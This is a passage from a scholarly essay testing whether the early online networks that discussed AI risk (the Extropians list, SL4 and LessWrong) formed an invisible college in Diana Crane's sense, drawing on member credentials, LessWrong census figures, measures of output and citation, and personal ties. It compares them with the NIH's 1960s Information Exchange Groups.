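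Five of the eight had doctorates by the end of 2000, so it is wrong to call the group "uncredentialed", though that would have been closer to the truth a few years earlier. When McClellan visited in March 1995, More was working on a doctoral thesis about personal identity. Hanson, whom McClellan called the chief thinker in the Extropians' magazine, was also a graduate student, although he had already published research on machine learning from his time at NASA. Bostrom was still a student. Several of these people earned their credentials while the discussion was going on, so using their later titles makes the 1990s list sound more distinguished than it was.

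Hanson and Yudkowsky, two of LessWrong's leading figures, had sharply different credentials. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their arguments about how suddenly an AI might become far more capable than people. It identifies Hanson as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It lists Yudkowsky as a research fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the book and called him "the foremost researcher" on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was already signing messages to the Extropians list as a research fellow in 2001. This was a real job, but it would be misleading to treat it as an academic post, because he had helped to found the organisation and no university or outside body had examined his work before he got the job.

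Dai's career shows how little we can infer about somebody's ability from a missing credential. While at Microsoft he applied for two cryptography patents, in 1995 and 1997, the first with Josh Benaloh. He wrote Crypto++, a library of encryption software, and in 1998 he proposed a digital currency called b-money, which the original Bitcoin paper later cited. This work was all in cryptography, though, and did not make him an expert on AI.

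Whether these doctorates count depends on which fields are relevant. If only AI and computer science are, most of the five don't count, since they were in philosophy, mathematics, social science and nanotechnology. Hanson would still qualify because of his machine-learning research. This standard seems too strict. Philosophy bears on what aims a superintelligent machine would have and whether anyone could give it good ones, and economics bears on how quickly it could outgrow the rest of the economy. A doctorate in philosophy is relevant to some of this work, but it gives no special authority on how to build the machine.

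The eight are also a poor sample. They are on the list because they became well known, and a doctorate or a university post may have helped some of them do that. Crane counted even the transients, whose equivalents here are the people who posted once or twice about AI risk in 1999 and were never heard of again. They may well have had fewer credentials than Bostrom or Hanson.

Credentials matter less to the comparison with an invisible college than they might seem to, because Crane's rule for deciding who belonged took no account of diplomas. Under an adapted version of her rule, Yudkowsky would easily count as a member, but a computer science professor who read SL4 every day and never posted would not.

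### Who read LessWrong

The best evidence on readers' credentials comes from the censuses that LessWrong users have organised since 2009. In 2023, 558 people responded. Of the 548 who gave their highest degree, 55 (10.0 per cent) had a PhD, 122 a master's degree, 192 a bachelor's degree and 116 a high-school diploma. Only 23 people (4.2 per cent) were academics on the teaching side, compared with 196 who worked for businesses and 143 who were students. By field, 183 worked or studied in practical computing, 82 (15.6 per cent) in AI and 10 in philosophy.

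"Uncredentialed" therefore fits most of these readers, with some reservations. The published results do not show which respondents had refereed publications, and somebody who did research at a university without teaching may not have ticked the box for academics. On the other hand, the PhDs could be in any subject, so some may not have been relevant credentials. The respondents' median age was 29, and 29 per cent had not completed their formal education, so some of those without a doctorate in 2023 were probably on their way to one.

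Of the 549 people who answered the question about site use, 233 (42 per cent) had never posted or commented. Of these, 124 read the site without an account and 109 had an account. Another 122 had commented but never written a post, while 129 had written at least one post that received a front-page tag.

Results from other years are broadly similar on degrees and very different on AI.

| Census | Responses | PhD | Academic teaching | AI as field of work or study | Never posted or commented |
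|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 6% | 4.4% | 3.9% | Not reported |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 6% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 46% |
| 2022 | 186 | 9.2% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 28% |
| 2023 | 558 | 10.0% | 4.2% | 15.6% | 42% |
| 2024 | 279 | 8.8% | 2.9% | 15.4% | 33% |

The share of respondents working or studying in AI was about four times as high in the 2020s as in 2011 and 2012. Part of the reason must be that AI had become a large industry, and the 2024 organiser noted that AI was getting hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. The share with a PhD also rose, from 6 per cent to around 9 or 10. But the mean age of respondents had risen from 27.8 in 2012 to 30.5 in 2023, and the share who were students had fallen from about 40 per cent to 26. An ageing readership would include more people with PhDs even if it attracted the same kind of person as before.

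Differences between the later years mean very little, because only 17 people reported a PhD in 2022. Even if that year's respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 9.2 per cent would have been about four percentage points either way.

The next census ran from December 2025 into January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis at the end of January. In June 2026, *Surveys*, LessWrong's list of surveys and results, still had no results for it.

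### Why the census cannot describe the people who wrote about AI risk

None of these samples was random, because people chose whether to take part. In 2023 three-quarters of respondents found the census through LessWrong, a sixth through the chat service Discord and 16 people through one podcast. The organiser had advertised it in different places to see which worked. A mention on a different podcast might have brought in slightly different respondents.

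Self-selection probably caused contributors to be overrepresented among respondents in some years, since people who write for a site are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it than people who rarely visit it. In 2024, 27 per cent of respondents had written a post with a front-page tag, and the organiser did not believe that this was true of users in general.

But the censuses also missed many contributors. In 2012 the user Vladimir Nesov counted 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments on LessWrong. Only about 620 respondents to that year's census had ever written a comment or post, so it must have missed more than half of the people Nesov counted. The organiser knew of people who seemed to build their lives around the community but had never taken the census.

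Readers also came and went faster than writers. About three-quarters of the 2012 respondents who had posted in the site's main section had taken the previous year's survey, compared with about a quarter of those who only read. An average over all respondents therefore describes a changing audience much better than it does a lasting core.

Even with a perfect census, the published totals would not show how many writers of front-page posts had PhDs, because each question is totalled separately. Suppose that the same 549 people had answered the 2023 questions about degrees and site use. Of these, 55 (10 per cent) had PhDs and 129 had a front-page post. The share of those 129 writers with a doctorate could be anywhere from zero, if all the PhDs were among the other 420 respondents, to 43 per cent, if all 55 were among the writers.

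People who wrote about AI risk are even harder to identify, because a front-page post could be about anything and the published totals do not separate those who wrote on this subject. The organisers released many respondents' individual answers, so a researcher could count the PhDs among the 2024 respondents who identified with the AI alignment community. That would be an improvement, but people can identify with the community without writing about AI risk. The count also could not be applied to SL4 in 2002 or the Extropians in 1996, because by 2024 AI alignment was already an occupation. For those earlier years, someone would have to list the people who wrote about AI risk and look up each one's education, including those who used pseudonyms.

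## Measuring output and influence without journals

Someone following Crane would list the people who wrote about AI risk, then sort them by how much they had produced. Crane measured this by counting journal papers, which suited her purpose well because a paper has named authors and a date, an editor has accepted it, and by convention later writers who use it must cite it. For example, by 1989 two citation indexes had recorded more than 385 publications that cited Crane's own book.

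Messages on SL4 left no such trail, because citation indexes did not cover mailing lists and academic authors rarely cited them. The messages also varied greatly in value, from single lines to original work such as Justin Corwin's reports on his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out of confinement. If Crane had applied her method to SL4 unchanged, she would have found almost no output, and the network would have failed her test because its members wrote on a mailing list instead of in journals.

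### Counting messages and text

The simplest substitute is to count messages. This measures how often a person joined in, and it favours people who send many short replies over those who write one careful essay. It also includes messages that contain little of the sender's own work. In *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, Fox (2008) told SL4's subscribers about a Singularity Institute conference in San Jose. He wrote about thirty words himself and pasted in a press release naming 21 speakers. His message counts as much as Corwin's report on an experiment.

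It is also doubtful that message counts are distributed like paper counts. Output in journals roughly follows Lotka's law, under which the number of authors who write *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². If 100 authors write one paper each, about 25 write two, 11 write three and one writes ten. A common explanation is that publishing makes it easier for a scientist to get the money, students and reputation that lead to the next paper.

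In *Productivity in the Internet mailing lists*, Kuperman (2006) tested the law on two academic lists, one for linguists in general and one on the history of English. The fit was poor to moderate, but better on the general list, which had stricter moderators. He suggested, as a preliminary hypothesis, that early success does less to bring later success where almost every message is accepted. If he is right, the most frequent poster on a list may simply have had the most free time, whereas Crane's high producers had each had more than ten papers accepted by editors.

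Measuring output by volume of text gives more weight to long essays, but it also counts quotations, signatures and anything the sender has copied. Fox's press release would put him ahead of someone who had written a thoughtful page. Limiting the count to messages about AI would not exclude the press release, because it mentions AI repeatedly.

The Extropians list's own statistics for 23 May to 3 June 1994, which NetSurfer forwarded, show how much message counts and amount of text can differ as measures of output. There were 24 messages from 21 posters. Three posters sent two each and the rest sent one, so hardly anyone stands out by number of messages. The table compares the three people who posted twice with the two who wrote the most text.

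| Start of e-mail address | Messages | Share of messages | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| more | 1 | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| pcm | 1 | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| johnkc | 2 | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| david | 2 | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| nancc | 2 | 8.3% | 4.6% |

An equal share for each of the 21 would have been 4.8 per cent of the text. The first address, which was at the University of Southern California and almost certainly belonged to Max More, had nearly four times that share from a single message. The top three together wrote 36.9 per cent. Measuring text therefore shows the movement's founder leading a conversation that would look equal if one only counted messages.

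Neither conclusion would be safe, because this was a quiet period and can't be used to judge the list as a whole. Traffic was about three messages a day, compared with a long-run average of about 45. NetSurfer joked to Tim, a former member, that the list had quieted down since he left. If More had sent his one message a little later, the largest individual share of the text would have dropped from 18 to 13 per cent.

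The figures also need some cleaning. One of the 21 "posters" was the list's administrative address. The heading covers twelve days, but dividing the total of 61,156 bytes by the stated daily average of 8,736 gives seven days, so either the dates or the averages are wrong.

### Links, votes and citations

On LessWrong, a link from one post to another is the nearest thing to a citation. But writers link to earlier posts for different reasons. Some links point to a post the writer thinks is wrong, and others to a post that explains jargon, much as a scientist cites a standard method. Yudkowsky's early posts also link heavily to one another, so a raw count would overstate his influence on other writers. Self-links are easy to remove, but someone would have to read the remaining links in context to learn their purpose.

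Links are much less useful for the two mailing lists, because people there usually answered a message by quoting it and had no reason to link to it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports that most of the links people did include had stopped working. Replies are a better record of attention on a list, but people also reply to mistakes, so a member who is often wrong could rank high in a count of replies. One reader of SL4, for example, remembered the frustration of dealing with a member who kept misunderstanding basic computer science.

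Votes are available only for LessWrong, so they cannot support a comparison of all three networks. A post's score measures approval among the site's users and depends on how many of them were there to vote. Fifty points in 2015, when very few people were using the site, meant more than fifty points in a busy year. A technical post that only a few dozen people can follow also tends to score lower than a readable one about everyday life, even if it matters more to research on AI risk. A high score also does not show whether anyone outside the site read the post.

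Citations in books and papers show some influence on outsiders, and they come closest to what Crane's discipline was used to. But they arrive late and often go to somebody else. Scientific American's *What's wrong with citation analysis?* points out that citing a review article instead of the research it summarises deprives the original researchers of a citation. The same can happen to a mailing list. If Hanson or Bostrom put an argument from the Extropians list into a paper, later authors would cite the paper, and a programmer such as Finney who had helped to work out the argument would be missing from the citation record.

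A paper can also cite work that did not influence it. The Bitcoin paper cites Wei Dai's informal proposal, b-money, but Dai has said that, as far as he understood, Bitcoin's creator arrived at the idea independently and learned of b-money only afterwards.

### Applying Crane's groups to a full archive

The full Extropians archive would allow a much better analysis than a few days of messages from 1994. Its roughly 2,000 authors wrote an average of 65 messages each. Applying Crane's cut-off of ten papers to raw message counts would class many casual members as high producers, because a keen subscriber could send ten messages in an evening, while a scientist may take ten years to publish ten papers.

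A fairer unit would be everything one person wrote in one thread. The analyst would first combine each person's addresses, then remove quotations, signatures, announcements and copied text. She would count one piece for each thread in which that person made a substantial argument about AI risk. Somebody who sent 40 messages in six such threads would have six pieces and, if still active, would be a medium producer. Somebody who sent 300 messages about cryonics and made two arguments about AI would have two pieces, and would be an aspirant or a transient. Articles and papers on AI risk would also count as pieces, wherever they appeared.

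Crane's limits of four and ten are as arbitrary for threads as for papers, so the analyst should try others, perhaps three and eight or eight and twenty, and see whether the same people stay at the top. Defining high producers as the top 5 per cent of authors, which is about their share among Crane's sociologists, would identify a core even where output was nearly equal, because every archive has a top 5 per cent. The share of the work these people produced is more informative. If they wrote 7 per cent of the pieces, there is no meaningful productive core, but if they wrote half, there may be one.

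Crane's groups also distinguish people who stayed in the area from people who left it, but someone can leave a mailing list and keep working on the same problem. Dai stopped starting threads on SL4 in 2008 but went on writing about related questions on LessWrong. In an analysis of SL4 alone, he would look like a defector. By 2011 one reader was complaining that Dai's work was hard to find because it was scattered over SL4, LessWrong and three other lists. The count therefore has to cover everywhere each author wrote, which means matching names and pseudonyms by hand.

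With these precautions, the analyst would have a reasonable measure of productivity. Nobody seems to have done this analysis for the Extropians or SL4, so it is unknown whether either had a productive core in Crane's sense.

### Counts of alignment research

The best-known attempt to count this kind of writing, *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022), covers a later period. Kirchner and colleagues collected work on AI alignment from forums as well as papers, because researchers in the field share ideas through several media to save time. They found that output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. A few authors had written a great deal and most had written little.

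Crane would have expected this uneven output, but it is weak evidence for an invisible college because most kinds of writing have a few prolific authors. Their finding that several subfields were emerging in parallel is more relevant, because those subfields would give an invisible college separate groups to link.

Kirchner and colleagues' figures describe the field before the recent boom in AI, and they were incomplete even then, since a classifier trained on the collection could pick out relevant articles that it didn't include. The figures are also of little use for studying SL4 in 2002, when almost nobody had a paid job in alignment.

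A newer count is much larger. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a database that a former trader built with Claude, an AI model. Claude first found about 350 papers on AI safety. The search then expanded to every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000.

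That is an average of more than 600 papers a year, but comparing this figure with Kirchner and colleagues' 400 would not show a reliable trend, because the older collection included forum posts and the newer one has very few. A paper's chance of getting in also depended on which 350 papers Claude started with and whether the paper cited them. The database's maker thought most of its papers were not substantive and that academics had written them mainly to advance their careers. A count of papers would give these the same weight as the most useful work in the field.

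The search by citations left out some influential work too. A reader suggested adding papers from Transformer Circuits, a website that publishes research on the inner workings of neural networks. Most were already in the database, but two were missing. The reader had overlooked the others because their copies on arXiv, the preprint server, had almost no citations. The database also had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal known for its interactive articles. Another reader asked for more LessWrong posts, and the maker agreed there were too few but had found no systematic way to collect them. In 2026 it was still hard to measure informal writing with tools that depend on formal citations.

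Growth in alignment papers also has to be compared with growth in AI research generally. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about nineteen times as many in 2025, an increase of around 44 per cent a year. NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences in that study, accepted about 5,286 papers in 2025. A field whose output grew twentyfold over the same period may have grown mainly because AI research did.

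Counts of papers have recently become a worse guide to how much work a person has done. Contaldi (2026) found that arXiv submissions had risen by about 9 per cent a year for three decades, then jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the release of AI models that could work by themselves for long periods. He used such a model to gather and analyse the data and write the first draft. Single-author papers rose by 70 per cent within a year in mathematics and in condensed-matter physics. The jump did not appear in arXiv's AI categories, so it does not explain the growth in safety papers there. It still affects any future use of Crane's cut-offs, because an author with eleven papers may no longer have spent years on the problem.

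### Whether members recruited one another

Crane thought that research areas grow along an S-shaped curve because existing members draw in new ones. But the number of authors can also rise for another reason. Contaldi found that two-thirds of the increase in mathematics papers came from a larger number of distinct authors, and the timing suggests that AI tools, rather than contact with other mathematicians, brought many of them in.

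SL4 may have declined because its members began posting elsewhere, although the decline resembles the end of an S-curve, when few possible recruits remain. Kaufman (2011), in *Online Community Aging*, graphed the monthly postings on SL4 and three other declining lists and found that each had far less discussion than before but still had some. He thought that people who had stopped paying much attention occasionally answered an interesting message in their inbox, but mostly posted their own interesting ideas elsewhere.

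If Kaufman is right, we can infer little about interest in AI risk from SL4's decline. Crane's curve shows how many people have published on a problem, wherever they published, so a member who moved from SL4 to Overcoming Bias or LessWrong still belonged to the area. Kaufman wanted data on how people move between online communities, but expected it to be inaccessible, in the server logs of many small sites. In this case, the public archives could show some of these moves, at least for people who kept the same name.

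The Extropians also posted less over time but did not stop. Their original archive has 130,000 messages from about eight years, and the later list brings the total to 256,000 over 20 years. The average therefore fell from roughly 16,000 messages a year to 10,500. Again, the fall could mean that fewer people were joining, that members were writing less, or that they had moved to another site.

LessWrong's rise is only partly consistent with recruitment through personal contact. Some early users came from SL4 and may have brought friends. But the site also inherited the readers of Overcoming Bias, and many people who had never spoken to a member discovered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. After its decline, LessWrong recovered when a full-time team took over. The yearly number of newcomers on a logistic curve rises once and then falls, so a second rise would need another explanation.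 Paid staff and new software are more plausible explanations than a sudden increase in personal contact.

The number of people employed in AI safety has grown more steadily. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, up from the 400 he had estimated for 2022. He listed 70 technical organisations and guessed the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn pages and the research it had produced.

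An exponential curve fitted the technical workforce best, with growth of 21 per cent a year, while a straight line fitted the non-technical workforce well. Crane linked linear growth to a lack of personal contact. Taken literally, this would imply that people in AI policy hardly talk to one another, which is very hard to believe because their work consists largely of meetings.

The historical part of McAleese's curve can't support this sort of interpretation anyway, because his model assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, had 30 safety researchers in his data, so the model also counts 30 in 2010. The curve can rise only when somebody founds a new organisation, even if most of the real growth came from hiring at old ones. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese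 agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. His 2022 analysis counted fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new one counted more than 100 for the same year. The reader inferred that McAleese was finding people years after they had started, so the 2025 total might be far too low. McAleese attributed the change to a longer list of organisations and to the new model's assumption about their size. The number of researchers has probably grown since 2022, but the exact rate is uncertain, and some of the measured increase comes from better counting.

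Even accurate totals would not show how people entered the field. A more direct test would use the archives to check whether subscribers who had exchanged messages with someone already writing about AI risk were more likely to start writing about it than subscribers who had not. Suppose 100 subscribers had such an exchange in one year and 400 did not, and 20 people in each group wrote about AI risk for the first time the next year. The rates would be 20 per cent and 5 per cent, which would suggest that the exchanges helped recruit people. The difference might still arise because people already interested in AI were more likely to start an exchange, so the analyst would want to compare people who had shown similar interests beforehand.

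### Low citation and low influence

Defenders of the networks can reasonably reply that academics rarely cited mailing lists because they rarely cited informal writing of any kind. Conversations with a supervisor or over a conference lunch leave no citation, though some of a researcher's best ideas may come from them, according to Scientific American. The magazine quotes Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, critics of citation analysis, who thought the only way to discover what had influenced a piece of research was to "head for the lab bench, stick close to the scientist as he works".

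It is too late to observe the Extropians of the 1990s directly, but the archives preserve some of the exchanges an observer would have wanted to see. A few comparisons could help distinguish a habit of not citing from a lack of influence.

One could begin with authors who discussed a question on a list and later published a paper on it. If they praised an argument on the list and used it in the paper without citing it, their citations must leave out some influence. Drafts and acknowledgements would help, since people often thank someone they do not cite. The analyst would have to check that the argument was not already common elsewhere. For example, an idea about superintelligent machines that appeared on SL4 in 2001 might have come from a science-fiction novel that both the poster and the paper's author had read.

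Authors who do cite informal writing would be a useful comparison. Many alignment researchers cite blog posts in their papers. If they regularly cite LessWrong posts on a question but don't cite earlier SL4 messages on it, their citation habits are unlikely to fully explain the omission. They may not know about the messages, or may have found nothing useful in them. The comparison would have to allow for how much easier LessWrong posts are to find than messages in an old archive.

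Some people also turned posts into formal papers without changing the argument much. If academics ignored the post but often cited the paper, they probably overlooked the post more because of its form than the quality of its idea. Low influence is the more likely explanation if the paper attracted no more attention than the post. Form may also explain why the arXiv copies of some Transformer Circuits papers had almost no citations, if researchers were citing the web pages instead.

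## Tracing personal ties between members

Personal ties are the best evidence for comparing the three networks to an invisible college. Some people who discussed AI risk in them argued with one another for more than a decade, and several worked for one another's organisations or published in one another's books. Crane asked the sociologists she studied about informal discussion, joint publication, supervision and intellectual influence, and the online networks had some equivalent of each.

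### Discussing work

Discussion is the easiest kind of tie to find, because the lists existed for it. In 1998 Hanson, then a postdoctoral fellow in health policy, organised a discussion of Vinge's 1993 essay about the Singularity, much as a journal might organise a symposium. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including Yudkowsky and More. Vinge replied, the discussion moved to the Extropians list, and Hanson edited the results into one collection.

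In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians list about his exchange with Goertzel on SL4, which shows how far the networks overlapped. He was answering Brian Atkins, with whom he had planned the Singularity Institute earlier that year. Atkins had told the list that Yudkowsky was "working on" Goertzel, and hoped that Goertzel would start thinking more about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky wanted to convince Goertzel that an AI's intelligence would rise very quickly, or at least to get him to design for that possibility. By 2008, Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research, according to the conference announcement that Fox sent to SL4. The e-mails may have had little to do with his appointment, but he and Yudkowsky were clearly connected by more than a mailing list.

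A single reply on a mailing list is weaker evidence of a personal tie than a name given on Crane's questionnaire. Her respondents named people whose conversation they thought had mattered to their research, whereas list members often answered strangers they never addressed again.

### Writing together and supervising

Most of the joint publications came after the Extropians list's busiest years. Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropians list, worked there for many years, and the two wrote a long report on whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in software. Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which has two chapters by Yudkowsky and one by Hanson. By 2012 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had co-written a chapter on the ethics of AI.

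From 2005 to 2007, Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc each spent some time working with Yudkowsky on the mathematics of an AI that can reason about itself. They published very little of this work, partly because they did not want to speed up AI research before safety research had caught up. Co-authorship records therefore understate ties like these.

Supervision is harder to match, because nobody supervised a thesis on a mailing list. The nearest equivalent is the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme, which hosted groups of researchers for one to three months at a time. Between 2009 and 2011 these fellows and the institute's new research staff produced several working papers. A fellowship was much less than a doctorate, but it could still turn a LessWrong reader into someone who worked on the problem. The Extropians list and SL4 had nothing so organised.

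### Naming an influence

Yudkowsky began drafting *Coding a Transhuman AI* in response to Max More's comments on Vinge, which he thought underestimated how different an AI would probably be from a human. It became his first long account of how to build a benevolent superintelligence. Crane could have counted More as an influence, because a researcher can owe an idea to somebody he disagrees with.

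Other acknowledgements are weaker evidence of personal ties. When Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and Drexler also praised it. Both had evidently read it, but their praise does not establish that it changed their own work. Bostrom learned about AI and uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) after joining the Extropians list in 1995, but he credited the list rather than any particular person on it. Yudkowsky traced his conversion to the idea of the Singularity to page 47 of a book by Vinge, which he could have read without belonging to any network.

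### Links between separate groups

An invisible college also requires its productive members to belong to different groups and to keep up with one another. By 2008 there were several such groups, and their central members had formal connections as well as a shared history on the lists.

| Person | Main base | Connection with another group |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Had become an adviser to the Singularity Institute |
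| Robin Hanson | George Mason University | Research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute; wrote Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky |
| Ben Goertzel | Novamente, his AI company | Director of research at the Singularity Institute |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Wrote for Bostrom's book; debated Hanson |

This is very close to the arrangement Crane described, and it is the best single piece of evidence that the early discussion of AI risk had an invisible college. Some of the connections do not run through Yudkowsky. Hanson and Bostrom had a tie through Oxford, and Bostrom and Goertzel each had a position at the Singularity Institute. However, it is doubtful that those positions would have existed without Yudkowsky, because for many years the institute did little besides support his research.

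Some of the ties between members were older than the lists. When Hanson moved to California in 1984, he met the people behind Project Xanadu, an early attempt to build a worldwide system of linked documents. He also met Drexler, who showed him a draft of his book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*. Price's scientists shared their unpublished work in the same way. Hanson and many others from the Xanadu circle joined the Extropians list when it opened in 1991. The list therefore made an existing circle larger and easier to join.

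The same people then moved from one network to the next. Yudkowsky and Dai wrote in all three. Hanson and Finney went from the Extropians list to Overcoming Bias, and Finney later wrote for LessWrong. But these are well-known people, and a list of those who stayed doesn't show how many left.

The censuses suggest that few of LessWrong's later readers had such a long history. In 2023, 41 respondents (7.8 per cent) said they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, and the median respondent had found the community five years earlier. One person claimed 25 years, which the organiser could not explain because even SL4 only went back to 2000. That person may have been counting from the Extropians list, or may have mistyped the number.

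### Conferences, workshops and a private list

Meetings matter because people may learn things in person that they never write down, as Collins found in his study of laser builders. List members could meet at the Extropy Institute's Extro conferences and at gatherings of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000, Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Yudkowsky discussed creating an organisation devoted to AI safety. Their conversation led to the Singularity Institute, which opened that July.

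The Singularity Summits were much more public. Tyler Emerson, who had become the Singularity Institute's director in 2004, founded them in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The 2008 programme in Fox's announcement listed Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Vinge and Minsky alongside Intel's chief technology officer, the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, a science journalist and a correspondent for a financial news channel. The summits gave the institute access to academics and business leaders it might not otherwise have met. But the programme only shows who the 21 speakers were, not whether they had useful conversations with each other.

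The decision theory workshop and its private mailing list were closer to an invisible college than any of the conferences. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose. It raises unusual problems for an AI, which may have to deal with copies of itself or other agents that can read its program. In 2009 Yudkowsky began posting about these problems on LessWrong. The discussion led to a workshop and then to the mailing list, where a small group could work on the details.

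Dai was one of the contributors, and had already raised related questions on SL4. Under Yudkowsky's theory, an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of every copy of its reasoning. Under Dai's alternative, updateless decision theory, the agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it received any evidence about its situation. Yudkowsky described his theory in a 2010 paper. A LessWrong user later pointed out that the paper contained Yudkowsky's own results and that little of it came from the site. The group discussion had produced several versions of Dai's theory, which incorporated some of Yudkowsky's ideas.

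The members of this small group discussed a narrow problem personally, and more than one of them produced ideas. They also posted newer results on LessWrong, which served the private list roughly as a journal serves scientists who exchange drafts. If LessWrong contained an invisible college around 2010, this group is the most promising candidate. Its subject was decision theory, however, and most of those who argued about AI risk took no part.

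### How many LessWrong readers met

Most people who answered LessWrong's censuses had never been to one of its meetups.

| Attended LessWrong meetups? | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 328 (60.1%) | 175 (65.1%) |
| Once or a few times | 141 (25.8%) | 50 (18.6%) |
| Regularly | 77 (14.1%) | 44 (16.4%) |

In 2023, 73 per cent also said they otherwise had no physical contact with the community in their everyday lives. These figures do little to weaken or strengthen the case for an invisible college. Its members would be a small minority of readers, and 77 regular attenders are plenty for one. But a meetup in a pub may be about cooking or dating, and the published totals do not show whether the regular attenders were the people who wrote about AI risk.

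A question about work is more informative, because people who hire each other have a real tie. In 2024, 34 of 268 respondents (12.7 per cent) had found a job or an employee through the community at least once, and another 17 thought it might have been a factor. The census did not ask what the jobs were.

LessWrong's users still meet in Berkeley. *LessOnline 2026* (nomagicpill, 2026), an attendee's enthusiastic account of a conference there, describes employees of leading AI companies at dinner with hedge-fund founders and cinematographers, and students talking late into the night with teachers and software engineers. New ties may well begin at such dinners. Such a mix of occupations is to be expected in a community with many interests, and the few highly productive members Crane describes could only have been a small part of it.

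### The biologists' mailing list

In the 1960s biologists had something much like an e-mail list on paper. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes the Information Exchange Groups, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began setting up in 1961. A member sent in a preprint, a comment or anything else, and the NIH copied it and posted it to the whole group. Errett Albritton, who ran the scheme, called it a "continuing international congress by mail". Anyone above the level of graduate student was eligible, but each group's chair had the final say on who could join. By the end of 1965 the groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries, and the NIH had sent out 2,561 different memos.

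The first group worked on oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells store the energy they get from food. It grew from 32 members to 386 in four years. Price and Donald Beaver studied it in *Collaboration in an Invisible College* (1966) and found a small core of active researchers surrounded by a large, shifting population of collaborators. Crane soon found a similar structure among the rural sociologists. Price considered the group an invisible college even though its 386 members far exceeded his limit of about a hundred. Likewise, having 2,000 authors does not disqualify the Extropians list, provided that somebody can find its core.

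Some well-connected scientists saw no need for the scheme. Francis Crick had circulated informal papers in a private network called the RNA Tie Club for much of the previous six years, but he told Albritton that there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in the field. He later relented and sent the seventh group one of his best-known ideas about the genetic code. The biologist Sydney Brenner replied that existing informal contacts were enough. Their first reactions suggest that a mailing list is most valuable to people who are not yet in an invisible college. The existence of the Extropians list or SL4 is therefore poor evidence that its members were already in one.

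Journal editors ended the scheme. In April 1966 a meeting of the American Association of Immunologists voted 56 to 39 against publishing articles that had circulated in the immunology group. That September the editors of leading biochemical journals, 13 in all, met in Vienna and decided to reject any article that had circulated as a memo. The NIH, which was also facing a bill of about $400,000 a year, announced in November that it would close the groups the following March. *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Secret colleges end". David Green, who chaired the first group, thought the editors' stated concerns about copyright and unreviewed work hid a fear of losing prestige. Only the interferon group carried on, with about 250 members, until at least the late 1970s.

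The editors' threat worked because the biologists needed the journals. About 80 per cent of the memos were articles, and journals had accepted roughly a third of these before they went out. No editor could have closed SL4 this way, because hardly anyone there was writing for a journal. Its messages were often the only record of an argument.

Exceptions include Friendly AI, "oracle" AI that only answers questions, and an "AI nanny" that would hold back more dangerous systems, all of which members of the lists discussed before the ideas appeared in academic publications. Green said that memos reached members six months to a year before the journals did, but the gap for Friendly AI was much longer. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were discussing it on SL4 in 2000, and Yudkowsky's chapter on the subject came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. For most of those eight years, anyone who wanted to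 follow the discussion had to read the informal version.

The online networks debated more than the biologists in the Information Exchange Groups did. Albritton had hoped that his groups would argue, but Cobb finds no evidence that they argued more than before. Still, 94 per cent of members who answered a survey said that a memo had helped them with a research decision. SL4 consisted largely of argument. If informal discussion is what makes an invisible college, SL4 fits the concept better than the Information Exchange Groups do.

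The public archives are a more serious difference. Biologists outside the groups did not receive the memos, but anyone with a web browser could read SL4. This does not disqualify the three networks, since Crane's definition does not require secrecy, but it makes personal ties less necessary and so less likely to form. A reader could follow Hanson and Yudkowsky for years without either of them knowing he existed. The public archives also affect which sources historians have. The biologists' journal articles survive but no archive of their memos exists, whereas the surviving record of much of the early discussion of AI risk consists of informal messages.

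### Do mailing lists and blogs create collaborations?

Barjak (2006), in *The Role of the Internet in Informal Scholarly Communication*, notes that when academics began using e-mail, several authors expected it to increase informal communication between distant colleagues and disrupt local networks. The sociologist Uwe Matzat (1998), in *Science Communication and Internet Discussion Groups*, examined whether mailing lists and newsgroups open invisible colleges to outsiders among Dutch and English scientists in eight disciplines.

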